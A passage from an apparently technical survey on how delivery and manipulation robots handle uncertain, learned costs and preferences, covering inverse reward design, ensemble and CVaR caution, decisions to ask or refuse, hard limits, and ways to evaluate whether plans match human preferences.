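Some doubt about the operator's preference doesn't affect the route. If the higher cost were 2.5 per metre instead of 10, crossing the mulch would cost at most 50, and the robot should cross it whatever the operator thinks. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, the robot asks a question when the entropy of its beliefs about the person's goal exceeds a scaled cost of interrupting. That makes sense when different goals call for different help. But for the mulch, the entropy is the same whether the higher cost is 10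 or 2.5, so an entropy rule could make the robot ask a question whose answer wouldn't change its route.

### Inverse reward design

The robot needs a way to estimate the probabilities for mulch. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how a robot can work out which parts of its reward to doubt. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it.

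Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the stated reward as evidence about the environments Alice had in mind. They assume that she is likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour there, judged by her true preferences. The probability that her true weights are w, given the weights w̃ that she wrote, is then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's belief before it sees the reward Alice wrote. φ̃ contains the average feature totals of the robot's behaviour when it follows w̃ in the training environment, so w·φ̃ measures how good that behaviour is if w is correct. β is how good Alice is assumed to be at writing rewards, and Z(w) corrects for weights that make all behaviour look good. One way to approximate the robot's updated belief is to run maximum-entropy IRL as if Alice had given β demonstrations of that behaviour.

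No route in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava total is always zero and the lava weight has no effect on the formula. The robot's belief about lava therefore stays as it was before Alice wrote anything. Mulch had a gradient of zero in the IRL example for the same reason. Some of the rewards that remain possible penalise lava heavily, so a cautious planner avoids it.

In small grid worlds, this combination of inference and caution kept the robot out of lava much more often than following the stated reward did. It also helped with spurious cues. When two sensors had always agreed in training but disagreed about a new cell, the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. The method did worse when a terrain classifier processed the observations first. The robot then planned its training behaviour from the classifier's labels instead of the raw observations, which made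 it harder to infer a reward that fitted the behaviour and how much to doubt that reward.

The formula identifies which costs remain uncertain given the evidence, but it doesn't supply the 0.8 and 0.2 for mulch. Those depend on P(w), or on how much weight the robot gives to mulch's resemblance to bark chippings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot that avoids everything new will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, and they suggest using the remaining uncertainty to choose questions for the designer.

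### Why the average and the worst case both cause trouble

Planning for the expected reward ignores uncertainty about the reward. The average cost of mulch is 2.8 per metre, so the planner treats it exactly like a surface known to cost 2.8. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), in which a designer writes a separate reward for each environment, plans this way for simplicity and acknowledges the drawback.

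Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible rewards and choose the trajectory that does best under the worst of them. The chosen route can depend on where the planner arbitrarily sets zero cost. If it measures costs relative to the pavement route, the pavement costs 0 and the mulch costs either −40 or 140, so the planner chooses the pavement. If it measures costs relative to the mulch route, the mulch costs 0 and the pavement costs either 40 or −140, so the planner chooses the mulch, although the robot's beliefs haven't changed.

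This kind of planner therefore needs a sensible reference point. In the grid worlds, the average features of the training behaviour worked best, probably because the new maps resembled the old ones. If the reference is the starting position, the robot tends to stay where it is when uncertainty is high.

The planner can also look for the worst reward separately at each step or once for the whole trajectory. Searching at each step is more pessimistic because it can combine the worst features of several rewards. But it was more reliable in these tests, since a small sample of rewards may not include one that penalises every dangerous surface.

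### Disagreement within an ensemble

A way to estimate uncertainty that takes less computation is to train several reward networks from different random starting points and measure how much their scores differ. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested this on simulated tasks. Their planner generated 256 candidate movements around those of an imitation policy, scored them with a learned reward and executed an average of the candidates, weighted towards those with high scores. A cautious version scored each candidate by the average score of five networks minus one standard deviation.

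| Opening a drawer | Reward from 500 synthetic comparisons | Reward from 300 human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy, no search | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| One reward network, hard search | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Cautious ensemble, hard search | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

"Hard search" means that the planner put almost all the weight on the top-scoring candidates. When the person could choose, their choice matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time, so careless answers did not cause the failures. Further tests suggested that the failures came from the 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart, whose order the planner needed.

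Disagreement between the networks understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8, because networks trained on the same answers make the same mistakes. For example, five networks trained only on pleasant brown paths may all predict that mulch is fine.

Search makes such errors worse by favouring candidates that the reward overrates. Bakshi and Bose proved that

|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σ s

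where both gains are measured against an even average over the candidates. σ is the spread of the reward's errors among them, and s measures how far the planner concentrates on its favourites. An even average over all 256 has s = 0, an average over the top 64 has s = 1.7, and choosing only the best has s = 16. To guarantee an improvement from the single best candidate, its predicted gain must exceed 16 times the error spread. This is a worst case, but it shows why a planner should search less aggressively when it trusts its reward less.

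Bakshi and Bose estimated the error from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's candidates and adjusted the search accordingly. The drawer then opened in all 50 runs with each reward, though with the human-labelled reward this was because the rule turned the search off. The rankings came from the simulator's true reward, which a real robot doesn't have. When the person who had supplied the training comparisons ranked the pairs instead, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 when another person ranked them. Rankings from a second person can therefore reveal a bias that the reward learned from the first person's comparisons.

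Collecting new comparisons on the planner's own trajectories helped even more. When half of the 500 synthetic comparisons came from those trajectories, the cautious ensemble did about as well as it did with 2,000 collected in advance.

### Distance from the training data

A robot can also compare the embedding of a new patch with those from training and treat a large distance as a sign of unfamiliar ground. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such a distance shows only whether the features are unusual. A network that learned to separate pavement, grass and gravel may have discarded whatever distinguishes mulch from soil, in which case the mulch will look familiar. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves that, for networks trained on a single domain, distance scores can fail together when new inputs differ from the training data mainly in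 ways that training has compressed. The opposite error also happens, for example when familiar pavement looks unusual after dark.

PATERN can detect some of these errors by comparing how the ground looks with how it feels, but only after the robot has stepped on it.

Even a good measure of uncertainty needs a threshold. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) starts with the average uncertainty on familiar training trajectories. That average alone would probably flag a lot of familiar ground, so the evaluation kept only the most uncertain stretches, up to the number of terrain changes in the test. A robot in a new place wouldn't know how many terrain changes to expect.

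Unfamiliar ground may be good to drive on, so Bricarello and colleagues store predicted ground properties and their uncertainty in separate map layers. An operator can then change the penalty for uncertainty without retraining the predictor. *EVORA* (2023), an earlier off-road system, also separates lack of knowledge from variation in the terrain itself. Asking operators can settle whether they mind the robot crossing mulch, but not whether its wheels will slip there.

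### Choosing a level of caution

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, so it lies between the expected cost and the worst case. For the mulch, it is 200 over the worst fifth of outcomes, 92 over the worst half and 60 over the worst 90%. Because the expected costs are so close, ignoring the best tenth of outcomes makes the pavement as attractive as the mulch.

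Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) used CVaR on a full-size all-terrain vehicle in *TravSUITE*. They used IRL to train a network on about four hours of expert driving, and the network predicted a distribution over costs for each map cell. On a snowy 1.4 km course, the system had two collisions and averaged 4.79 m/s without CVaR. With CVaR it had no collisions, needed one intervention and averaged 4.49 m/s. The vehicle also encountered a group of traffic cones, which were absent from the training data. It planned a path through them without CVaR but went around them with it. The collision counts are too small to show how much CVaR reduces collisions in general, but the cones are a clear example of a planner choosing a better route by accounting for uncertainty.

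The system became more cautious at high speed and less cautious at low speed. This can free a vehicle hesitating in front of tall grass. On a campus, the same rule might eventually send a delayed robot through a flower bed, even though the delay is no evidence that the groundskeeper would mind the damage any less.

In *ProTrav* (2026), a coefficient sets the level of caution. A value of 0 gives the expected cost, 0.842 corresponds to 80% confidence and 1.645 to 95%. People's attitudes to risk could help set this value. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* that people give rare bad outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. In preliminary experiments on robots moving among people, rewards learned with a model that accounted for this had much lower regret when the users were risk-sensitive. An operator might therefore prefer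 the pavement even after hearing that the mulch has a lower expected cost.

Worst-case planning sends the robot on a detour around every new surface like the mulch, and on average eight in ten of these detours are unnecessary. The robot also gets no evidence that a detour was unnecessary, because it never tries the surface and nobody complains about a slightly late parcel.

### When to ask

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) compares the costs of acting and asking after a robot arm fails at a simulated task. The right repair costs 1, the wrong one costs 11 and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right 40% of the time, acting costs 7.0 on average and asking costs 5.4. If the diagnosis is right 80% of the time, acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8. Asking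 is better only when the diagnosis is right less than 59% of the time. That threshold falls to 24% if a question costs 6, and if a question costs 10, the robot should never ask.

Six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters did not follow this logic. Some asked every time, however high the penalty for asking, and one asked in only 19% to 29% of cases even when the penalty was low. Their stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether they were right. Larger models may do better, but these results are a good reason to base the decision to ask on measured accuracy. When the scripted person answered in natural phrasing, describing what they had seen instead of using the robot's own terms, the accuracy of two of the four models tested fell from nearly 80% to about 50%.

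Sometimes the robot can get the missing information itself. The camera images revealed little about why an object had slipped from the gripper, but a classifier using force data identified the cause 99% of the time. A closer look at the mulch may show what the surface is, but not the operator's preference about it.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, derives the thresholds for executing an instruction, asking about it or refusing it from costs that the operator sets. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20 and asking about one costs 2. Asking about a clear instruction costs 1, and executing it costs nothing. If an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise unsafe, executing it is better than asking when

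20(1 − p) < p + 2(1 − p)

which requires p to exceed 18/19, or about 95%. Refusing a clear instruction costs 4, so the robot should refuse when p is below 40%.

Derner's system estimates these probabilities from ten sampled answers and separate ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk. On household instructions, its average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, and it executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. In two new robot domains, its cost was significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons and significantly higher in none. The tests used only text, so they are better evidence of how well the system makes the decision than of how well it recognises an unfamiliar scene.

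The sampled answers alone were not enough. They were often unanimous, and every unanimous vote gets the same calibrated confidence. With two of the six model set-ups, that confidence was too low for the robot ever to execute a clear instruction. This matters for GIFT because its vote among ten answers gives no calibrated confidence in a match.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (*When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, 2026) tested a different method on a real robot arm that put a cup in one of two bins or a block in one of two holes. The robot samples ten possible movements, predicts their outcomes and has a vision-language model judge which ones fit the instruction. Conformal prediction then uses labelled examples to set a probability threshold, so that the options above it include all the suitable ones at least 85% of the time. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks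 the person what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take control.

| Share of steps needing human help | Cup | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Person watches and decides when to step in | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Ensemble disagreement prompted the most requests, probably because networks can disagree about how to grasp a cup even when every proposed grasp would work. The comparison somewhat favours conformal prediction because it counted a spoken question as only one step. The 85% guarantee assumes that new situations resemble the labelled examples, so it doesn't hold when a robot that set its threshold on pavement and grass reaches mulch.

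### Stopping and hard limits

Stopping to wait for an answer can cause problems too. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 junctions whose traffic lights had failed. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars sometimes asked for confirmation, and a surge of requests caused a backlog that added to congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that cars froze and caused traffic jams. The disruption caused by asking a question therefore depends on how many other robots are asking at the same time. A delivery robot should move to the side of the path before it waits.

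Some rules, such as avoiding collisions, shouldn't depend on a learned cost. Suppose hitting a bollard has a cost of 1,000 and the only other route has a cost of 1,100. A planner that only adds up costs will choose the collision. If training has underestimated the cost of a collision, the planner will make the same choice even when the detour is much shorter. Removing the colliding route before the search prevents both errors. CREStE similarly left solid obstacles to a separate module.

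*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits where a single violation would be catastrophic, and soft penalties where a constraint expresses a preference. Collisions therefore call for a hard limit, while a mild dislike of grass calls for a soft penalty. If an operator wants no exceptions to a no-go area, even one that only protects a flower bed, they can draw it on the map so the robot doesn't have to infer it.

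A robot can learn such limits from preferences, but less dependably. In the simulated tasks of *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), one existing method learned limits so strict that performance suffered, and another consistently broke the true limit. The paper's method better balanced performance with staying within the limit, although a robot given the true costs still performed best.

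Hard limits need accurate sensing, because a robot can't avoid a bollard it doesn't detect or respect a boundary if it misjudges its position. A safety margin helps with small errors but may close a narrow path. Hard limits can also leave no permitted route, for example when barriers block the pavement and the lawn is a no-go area. The review describes planners that relax a limit when they can't satisfy it, which is reasonable if the robot only has to exceed a speed limit slightly. If the only way through is across the lawn, the robot should wait and ask the operator, since only the operator can decide whether to allow an exception.

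## Testing whether plans follow human preferences

A delivery robot crosses an unfamiliar campus without touching a flower bed. This is weak evidence that it has learned to avoid flower beds, because its shortest route may not have passed any. A useful test includes places where the preferred route differs from the shortest one, and the researchers should decide what counts as a good route before they see the robot's plans. They can work in this order:

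1. Decide whose preferences the robot should follow and how to measure them.
2. Set aside separate test cases for each kind of new situation.
3. Choose baselines, from a planner with no preferences to one with the true costs.
4. Score the learned cost.
5. Score the plans.
6. Ask people to judge the plans.

### Deciding whose preferences count

Plans are easiest to score against simulated users, because researchers know their rewards exactly. To test CRED, Tung and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights, sorted them into ten clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a simulated user, which gave them a wide range of preferences. But a simulated user's preferences depend only on things the robot can already measure, and its answers usually follow the same formula the robot assumes. If a real operator dislikes noise and the robot has no feature for noise, tests with simulated users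 won't reveal the problem.

Researchers can also tell real people what to prefer. In CRED's delivery task, they asked participants to avoid asphalt roads and mentioned that grass might use more energy. They then scored the learned reward against weights of −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass and −1 for path length. A participant could follow those instructions and still treat asphalt and grass as equally bad, which would lower the score. The median correlation of 0.78 may therefore partly reflect how participants interpreted the instructions.

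People's own preferences matter most, but they are harder to score plans against. Each person could draw or drive a route before seeing the robot's plan, since the plan might influence their choice. The researchers should then report results for each person, because a robot that suits a courier perfectly and a groundskeeper not at all can have the same average score as one that half suits both.

### Testing one kind of novelty at a time

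Karnan and colleagues included a site with no new terrain. Before adaptation, PATERN's daytime routes there had an average Hausdorff distance of 0.54 from a human driver's route, compared with 2.31 at the site with unfamiliar pebble pavement. Without the familiar site, a reader couldn't tell whether the system struggled with pebbles or with campus paths in general. The two sites also had different layouts, so a better test would change only the surface.

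Amin and colleagues built separate test sets of household objects for different sources of confusion. One contained objects with similar names, such as a toothbrush and a paintbrush, and another contained objects that look alike, such as a broomstick and a paintbrush. A third contained sets that people could group in several ways: a metal paintbrush, a wooden pencil and a screwdriver might suggest art supplies or metal things. The researchers counted wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected objects separately. This showed something a single accuracy figure would have hidden: adjusting a similarity threshold could help the image and text methods with one source of confusion but still leave them prone to errors from another.

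"Unseen" also needs a precise meaning when a system includes a pretrained model. Modelling clay was new to GIFT's learned reward, but its language model had almost certainly been trained on text about clay. This advantage is legitimate, although it means the test doesn't measure how the system would handle an object rarely mentioned in text.

To test how the system handles a new person, researchers can keep the map fixed and use the preferences of someone who supplied no training data. They should test several changes together only after they know how the system handles each one alone.

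### Choosing baselines

Before adaptation, PATERN stayed on preferred ground for 71.6% of its route at the pebble site after dark. A planner that ignored the ground's appearance did so for 68.8%, so the learned preferences added very little and most of PATERN's score came from the layout of the site.

A planner without preferences is the most important baseline. Removing one part of the system shows whether that part matters, as when Amin and colleagues withheld the inferred reason from their language model. A planner with the true costs shows the best achievable result. All the methods should use the same planner, as they did in SPACER's route tests, because otherwise a better search could look like a better cost map. They should also use similar amounts of people's time, so if one method gets two more hours of labelling, another should get two more hours of demonstrations.

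### Why a cost can predict choices well and still give bad plans

Suppose a robot has learned the right cost for every surface except mulch, to which it assigns 0.5 per metre instead of 5. If mulch appears in 2% of the test comparisons and the robot gets all of those wrong, it still predicts 98% of people's choices. The robot then has to choose between 60 m of pavement, which costs 60, and 40 m of mulch, which has a learned cost of 20. It takes the mulch, whose true cost is 200, for a regret of 140. Because the planner picks routes with a low learned cost, underestimating the cost of mulch makes it choose mulch more often. An error that is rare in the test set can therefore be common in the plans.

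Small random errors have a similar effect. If a planner compares ten routes with the same true cost, and the learned totals have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5, the lowest total will be about 7.7 too low on average. With 100 routes, it will be about 12.5 too low. Comparing more routes therefore makes it more likely that the planner chooses one because of an error.

The test comparisons should therefore include routes the planner has chosen, paired with routes people would take. Intensive search made a learned reward fail in Bakshi and Bose's drawer-opening experiments, which also supports this.

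Testing only the plans has the opposite weakness, because a wrong cost function can produce good plans. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C. An agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B still goes to A, so its behaviour looks perfect. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite.

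### Comparing reward functions directly

Gleave and colleagues proposed a way to compare a learned reward with the true one without making any plans. Their measure, the equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC) distance, takes two steps. The first removes potential shaping, the kind of harmless bonus that the courtyard example attached to entering and leaving:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

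S and S′ are randomly drawn states, A is a randomly drawn action, and E is the average over those draws. Any shaping bonus changes the average by the opposite amount, so it cancels out. The second step finds the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance D is 0 if the rewards differ only in shaping and scale, and 1 if they are exact opposites. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the adjustment simplifies when the reward depends only on the state reached, as it does for an ordinary cost map. The adjustment then just subtracts a constant, so D depends on the plain correlation between the learned and true costs.

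Gleave and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated maze. They calculated how far several rewards were from the true one, using steps sampled from random movement, an expert, or a mixture of the two. They then moved the maze's wall, trained new agents on each reward and scored them by the true reward.

| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | True return with the wall moved |
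|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −22.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, agents trained on those with a small distance from the true reward behaved well in the changed maze. The researchers designed another reward, Mirage, to fool the measure. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The expert never goes near that spot, so the distance on expert steps was almost zero, yet agents trained on Mirage did worst of all. Measuring the distance on the mixture exposed the problem because the mixture included enough wandering. Like a set of comparisons, EPIC can miss an error in places the sample leaves out, so the sample should cover every kind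 of place the planner might choose.

Gleave and colleagues also proved a limit on regret that holds even under new dynamics:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward. K is large if the best behaviour under either reward relies on steps that are rare in the sample. With K = 10, ‖R‖ = 1, γ = 0.99 and a distance of 0.01, the limit on regret is 160, although a reward of 1 at every step would add up to 100. The theorem guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but it rarely gives a useful number for a real robot.

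The EPIC distance can also be zero when two sets of costs lead to different routes. In the campus example, adding 2 per metre to the cost of every surface sends the robot across the grass, with a regret of 20. But the new costs correlate perfectly with the old ones, so the EPIC distance over these surfaces is 0. Like Cao and colleagues' theorem, Gleave and colleagues' theory applies to agents that never stop, but a delivery robot stops at the door. The distance rises to 0.14 if the sample also includes the state after arrival, where both versions have zero cost, and weights all four states equally. EPIC also ignores the overall scale of the costs, although that scale affects how they trade off against J_goal.

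The calculation also needs the true reward, which real people can't supply. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a stand-in from a much larger set of answers. The distance from the reward being tested to the true reward is then at most its distance to the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance to the true reward, but someone still has to estimate the second distance.

### How different measures rank the same plans

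Mao and colleagues published several measures for the same routes. These are the results for the first of SPACER's seven environments, and lower is better in every column:

| Method | Hausdorff distance from the ideal route | Regret by the true costs | Regret by the method's own costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPACER | 14.78 | 1.40 | 10.27 |
| PACER | 23.21 | 9.55 | 13.84 |
| CLIPSeg, blended | 10.73 | 12.78 | 3.21 |
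| CLIPSeg, likeliest | 19.78 | 9.56 | 3.78 |

The blended version of CLIPSeg, a segmentation baseline, came closest to the ideal route by Hausdorff distance but had the highest true regret, about nine times SPACER's. Hausdorff distance depends only on where the routes are farthest apart and doesn't account for the ground they cross. A route 10 m from the ideal one that crosses a flower bed would score better than one 15 m away that follows another pavement. In the fourth environment, SPACER and the other version of CLIPSeg had Hausdorff distances of 15.0 and 14.8, but their regrets were 3.8 and 40.7.

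The last column shows how much more the ideal route costs than the chosen one on the method's own map. Mao and colleagues suggest that blended CLIPSeg did well here because its maps were blurry and gave everything a similar cost. For example, suppose a 60 m pavement and a 60 m strip of flowers truly cost 1 and 5 per metre, but a blurred map puts them at 3.1 and 2.9. The robot drives through the flowers. On its own map, the pavement costs only 12 more, but the true regret is 240. The column is still useful for checking the planner, because a negative value means the search missed a route that costs less on the method's own map.

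Staying on preferred ground can be misleading too. These are the results from PATERN's third environment, the site with bushes, after dark:

| Method | Hausdorff distance from the human's route | Share of route on preferred ground |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that ignores appearance | 3.69 | 43.6% |
| Cost based on a smooth ride | 7.37 | 99.4% |
| GANav | 1.42 | 100% |
| Daytime model with all preferences | 6.75 | 93.6% |
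| PATERN before adaptation | 5.76 | 100% |
| PATERN after adaptation | 0.76 | 100% |

Before adaptation, PATERN stayed on preferred ground for the whole route, but its routes were farther from the human's than those of the planner that ignored appearance. Karnan and colleagues warn that both the share of preferred ground and the distance from the human's route can be high if a robot keeps to preferred ground but never reaches its goal. For example, a robot that stops on the pavement after 5 m scores 100% for staying on preferred ground. Researchers should therefore report the share of completed trips alongside both measures.

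Researchers should also report measures they weren't trying to change. When Sethuraman and colleagues asked their robot to keep away from people in the kitchen, it stayed 0.59 m farther away on average, but it also stayed 0.52 m farther away when they asked for an efficient route instead. Without the second result, the first would look like a response to the request.

Regret avoids several of these problems, but averaging it can obscure a single terrible trip. If nine trips have no regret and the tenth has a regret of 90 because it goes through the flower bed, the average is 9. Ten slightly long detours could have the same average, and a groundskeeper would much prefer them. Reporting the highest regret of any trip, or the share of trips with regret above some limit, would distinguish these cases.

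### How much driving is enough

CREStE needed no interventions in two runs of about 100 m each at one unseen park. If interventions happen independently at a true rate of r per 100 m, the probability of seeing none in 200 m is e^(−2r), which falls to 5% when r is about 1.5. The result is therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1.5 interventions per 100 m.

| Result | Highest true rate per 100 m at 95% confidence |
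|---|---|
| None in 200 m | 1.5 |
| None in 600 m | 0.5 |
| None in 3 km | 0.1 |
| One in 1.9 km | 0.25 |

The last row is for CREStE's longest test, which is much stronger evidence than the perfect score in the park. By similar arithmetic, five successes in five pass-or-fail trials are consistent with a true success rate as low as 55%.

Even these limits are optimistic, because failures aren't independent. A robot that misjudges a kerb on one run will probably misjudge it on the next. Five runs at one site show how consistent the robot is there, but they provide little evidence about other sites. Driving ten different routes once each is a better test of how the robot handles new places than driving one route ten times.

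### When people disagree about the right answer

Karnan and colleagues used one human reference route per site, which can penalise a robot for taking a different route that people would also accept. If two people walk round opposite sides of a fountain, a robot that follows one of them exactly may be 20 m from the other's route. Averaging the two routes would not help, because the average goes through the water. Exact matching in the Google Maps study has the same drawback, since it counts a suggested route as wrong even if the driver might have been just as happy with it.

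It helps to collect several reference routes, as OVerSeeC did, and measure how far apart they are. If people's routes typically differ by 15 m, a plan 12 m from one of them is already within that variation, so this measure can't show that a closer plan is better. Disagreement also limits how well a reward network can match human comparisons. In CHOP, the two annotators for each scene agreed 79.3% of the time, so no network could match both of them on every comparison.

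Intervention counts depend on when the operator decides to step in. CREStE's operators took over whenever the robot was about to break a general rule. On PATERN's trail walk, the operator was supposed to take over for bad terrain choices only to prevent something catastrophic, such as a fall into the river. A few steps on mulch, which the operator had ranked low, would not necessarily have led to an intervention. PATERN's single terrain-related intervention is therefore not comparable with CREStE's rates.

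A nervous operator steps in early, so nobody finds out whether the robot would have corrected itself. Written rules for when to intervene reduce this problem, as does running the methods in random order without telling the operator which one is running. A second person can judge the recordings afterwards. Recording the reason for each intervention also helps, because otherwise a clipped kerb and a swerve into traffic count the same.

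### Asking people to judge the plans

*RobotArena ∞* (2025) is a benchmark that tests robots in simulated copies of real scenes. People watch two videos that start from identical conditions, without knowing which system produced each, and choose the better one or declare a tie. They also explain their choice in writing, which the researchers found made the judgements more accurate. Written reasons are particularly useful for testing preferences because people can mention something the robot has no feature for.

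The way people view a robot's plans can change which ones they prefer. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), 31 people judged the same 25 pairs of robot routes in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a first-person video. Choices made in any two views matched only 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random answers. Where the choices differed, people tended to accept shorter, straighter routes on video, some of which passed closer to the person in the scene. Some of this disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency, which the study couldn't measure because nobody judged the same pair twice in the same view. Still, someone who approves a route on an overhead map might object when the robot drives close to them.

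It also matters whose opinion a study collects. For *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026), 80 people watched overhead videos of a robot guiding someone and rated how competent they thought that person found the robot. This is an easy way to collect many ratings, but they are guesses about someone else's opinion.

*Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026) tests this more directly. A robot arm placed an object in a box beside two others. Each of 12 participants corrected the placement, once through a remote human operator and once through a voice agent with a fixed set of commands. The researchers then rearranged the other two objects, and the robot placed its object again without help. Participants watched and rated how satisfied they were with what the robot had learned.

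There were three tasks: protecting a fragile object from a heavy one, packing more or less tightly, and grouping related objects. After the rearrangement, the protection score didn't change significantly with either form of correction. The grouping score fell significantly with the voice agent, probably because the robot had stored "group it with Object 2" as a fixed direction and distance. The score is

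1 − d(related) / [d(related) + d(unrelated)]

where d is the distance to each of the other objects. If the robot puts its object 4 cm from the related one and 12 cm from the unrelated one, the score is 0.75. If the unrelated object is then moved to 4 cm away on the other side, the same stored rule scores 0.5.

The compactness score rose after the rearrangement, although the robot had received no further corrections, because the stored rule gave a tighter arrangement in the new layout. A better score in a new setting therefore isn't always a sign of better learning. The score is also higher for tighter packing even if the participant asked for loose packing. On the protection task, people were significantly more satisfied with the voice agent, but the study found no corresponding advantage in packing quality. These results concern new arrangements of identical blocks that the researchers had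 labelled heavy, fragile or soft, so they don't show how the robot would treat a real vase.

The user study of FLEX in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* tested a longer sequence of three stages. The scene changed between stages while the robot kept what it had learned, so later stages could expose errors that a single-scene test would have missed. At each stage, participants saw the robot's current movement next to a target movement based on the true reward. This made scoring unambiguous, but it tested only whether people could steer the robot towards a given target. The researchers ran the study only in simulation because some of the competing methods moved the arm erratically.

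Both studies had 12 participants recruited through universities. That sample is large enough to find large problems, but too small to show how often a system fails people with unusual preferences.

### A checklist for claims of generalisation

- Whose preferences did the researchers use, and did those people already hold them?
- What was new: the layout, the appearance, the ground or object, the context, or the person?
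- Had the robot visited the place before, or had a pretrained model probably met the object?
- How well did a planner with no preferences do on the same routes?
- Did the tests of the learned cost include routes that the planner chose?
- How often did the robot reach its goal, and how bad was its worst trip?
- How many different places and people did the test include, as opposed to repeated runs?
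- Did the operators and judges know which method they were watching?
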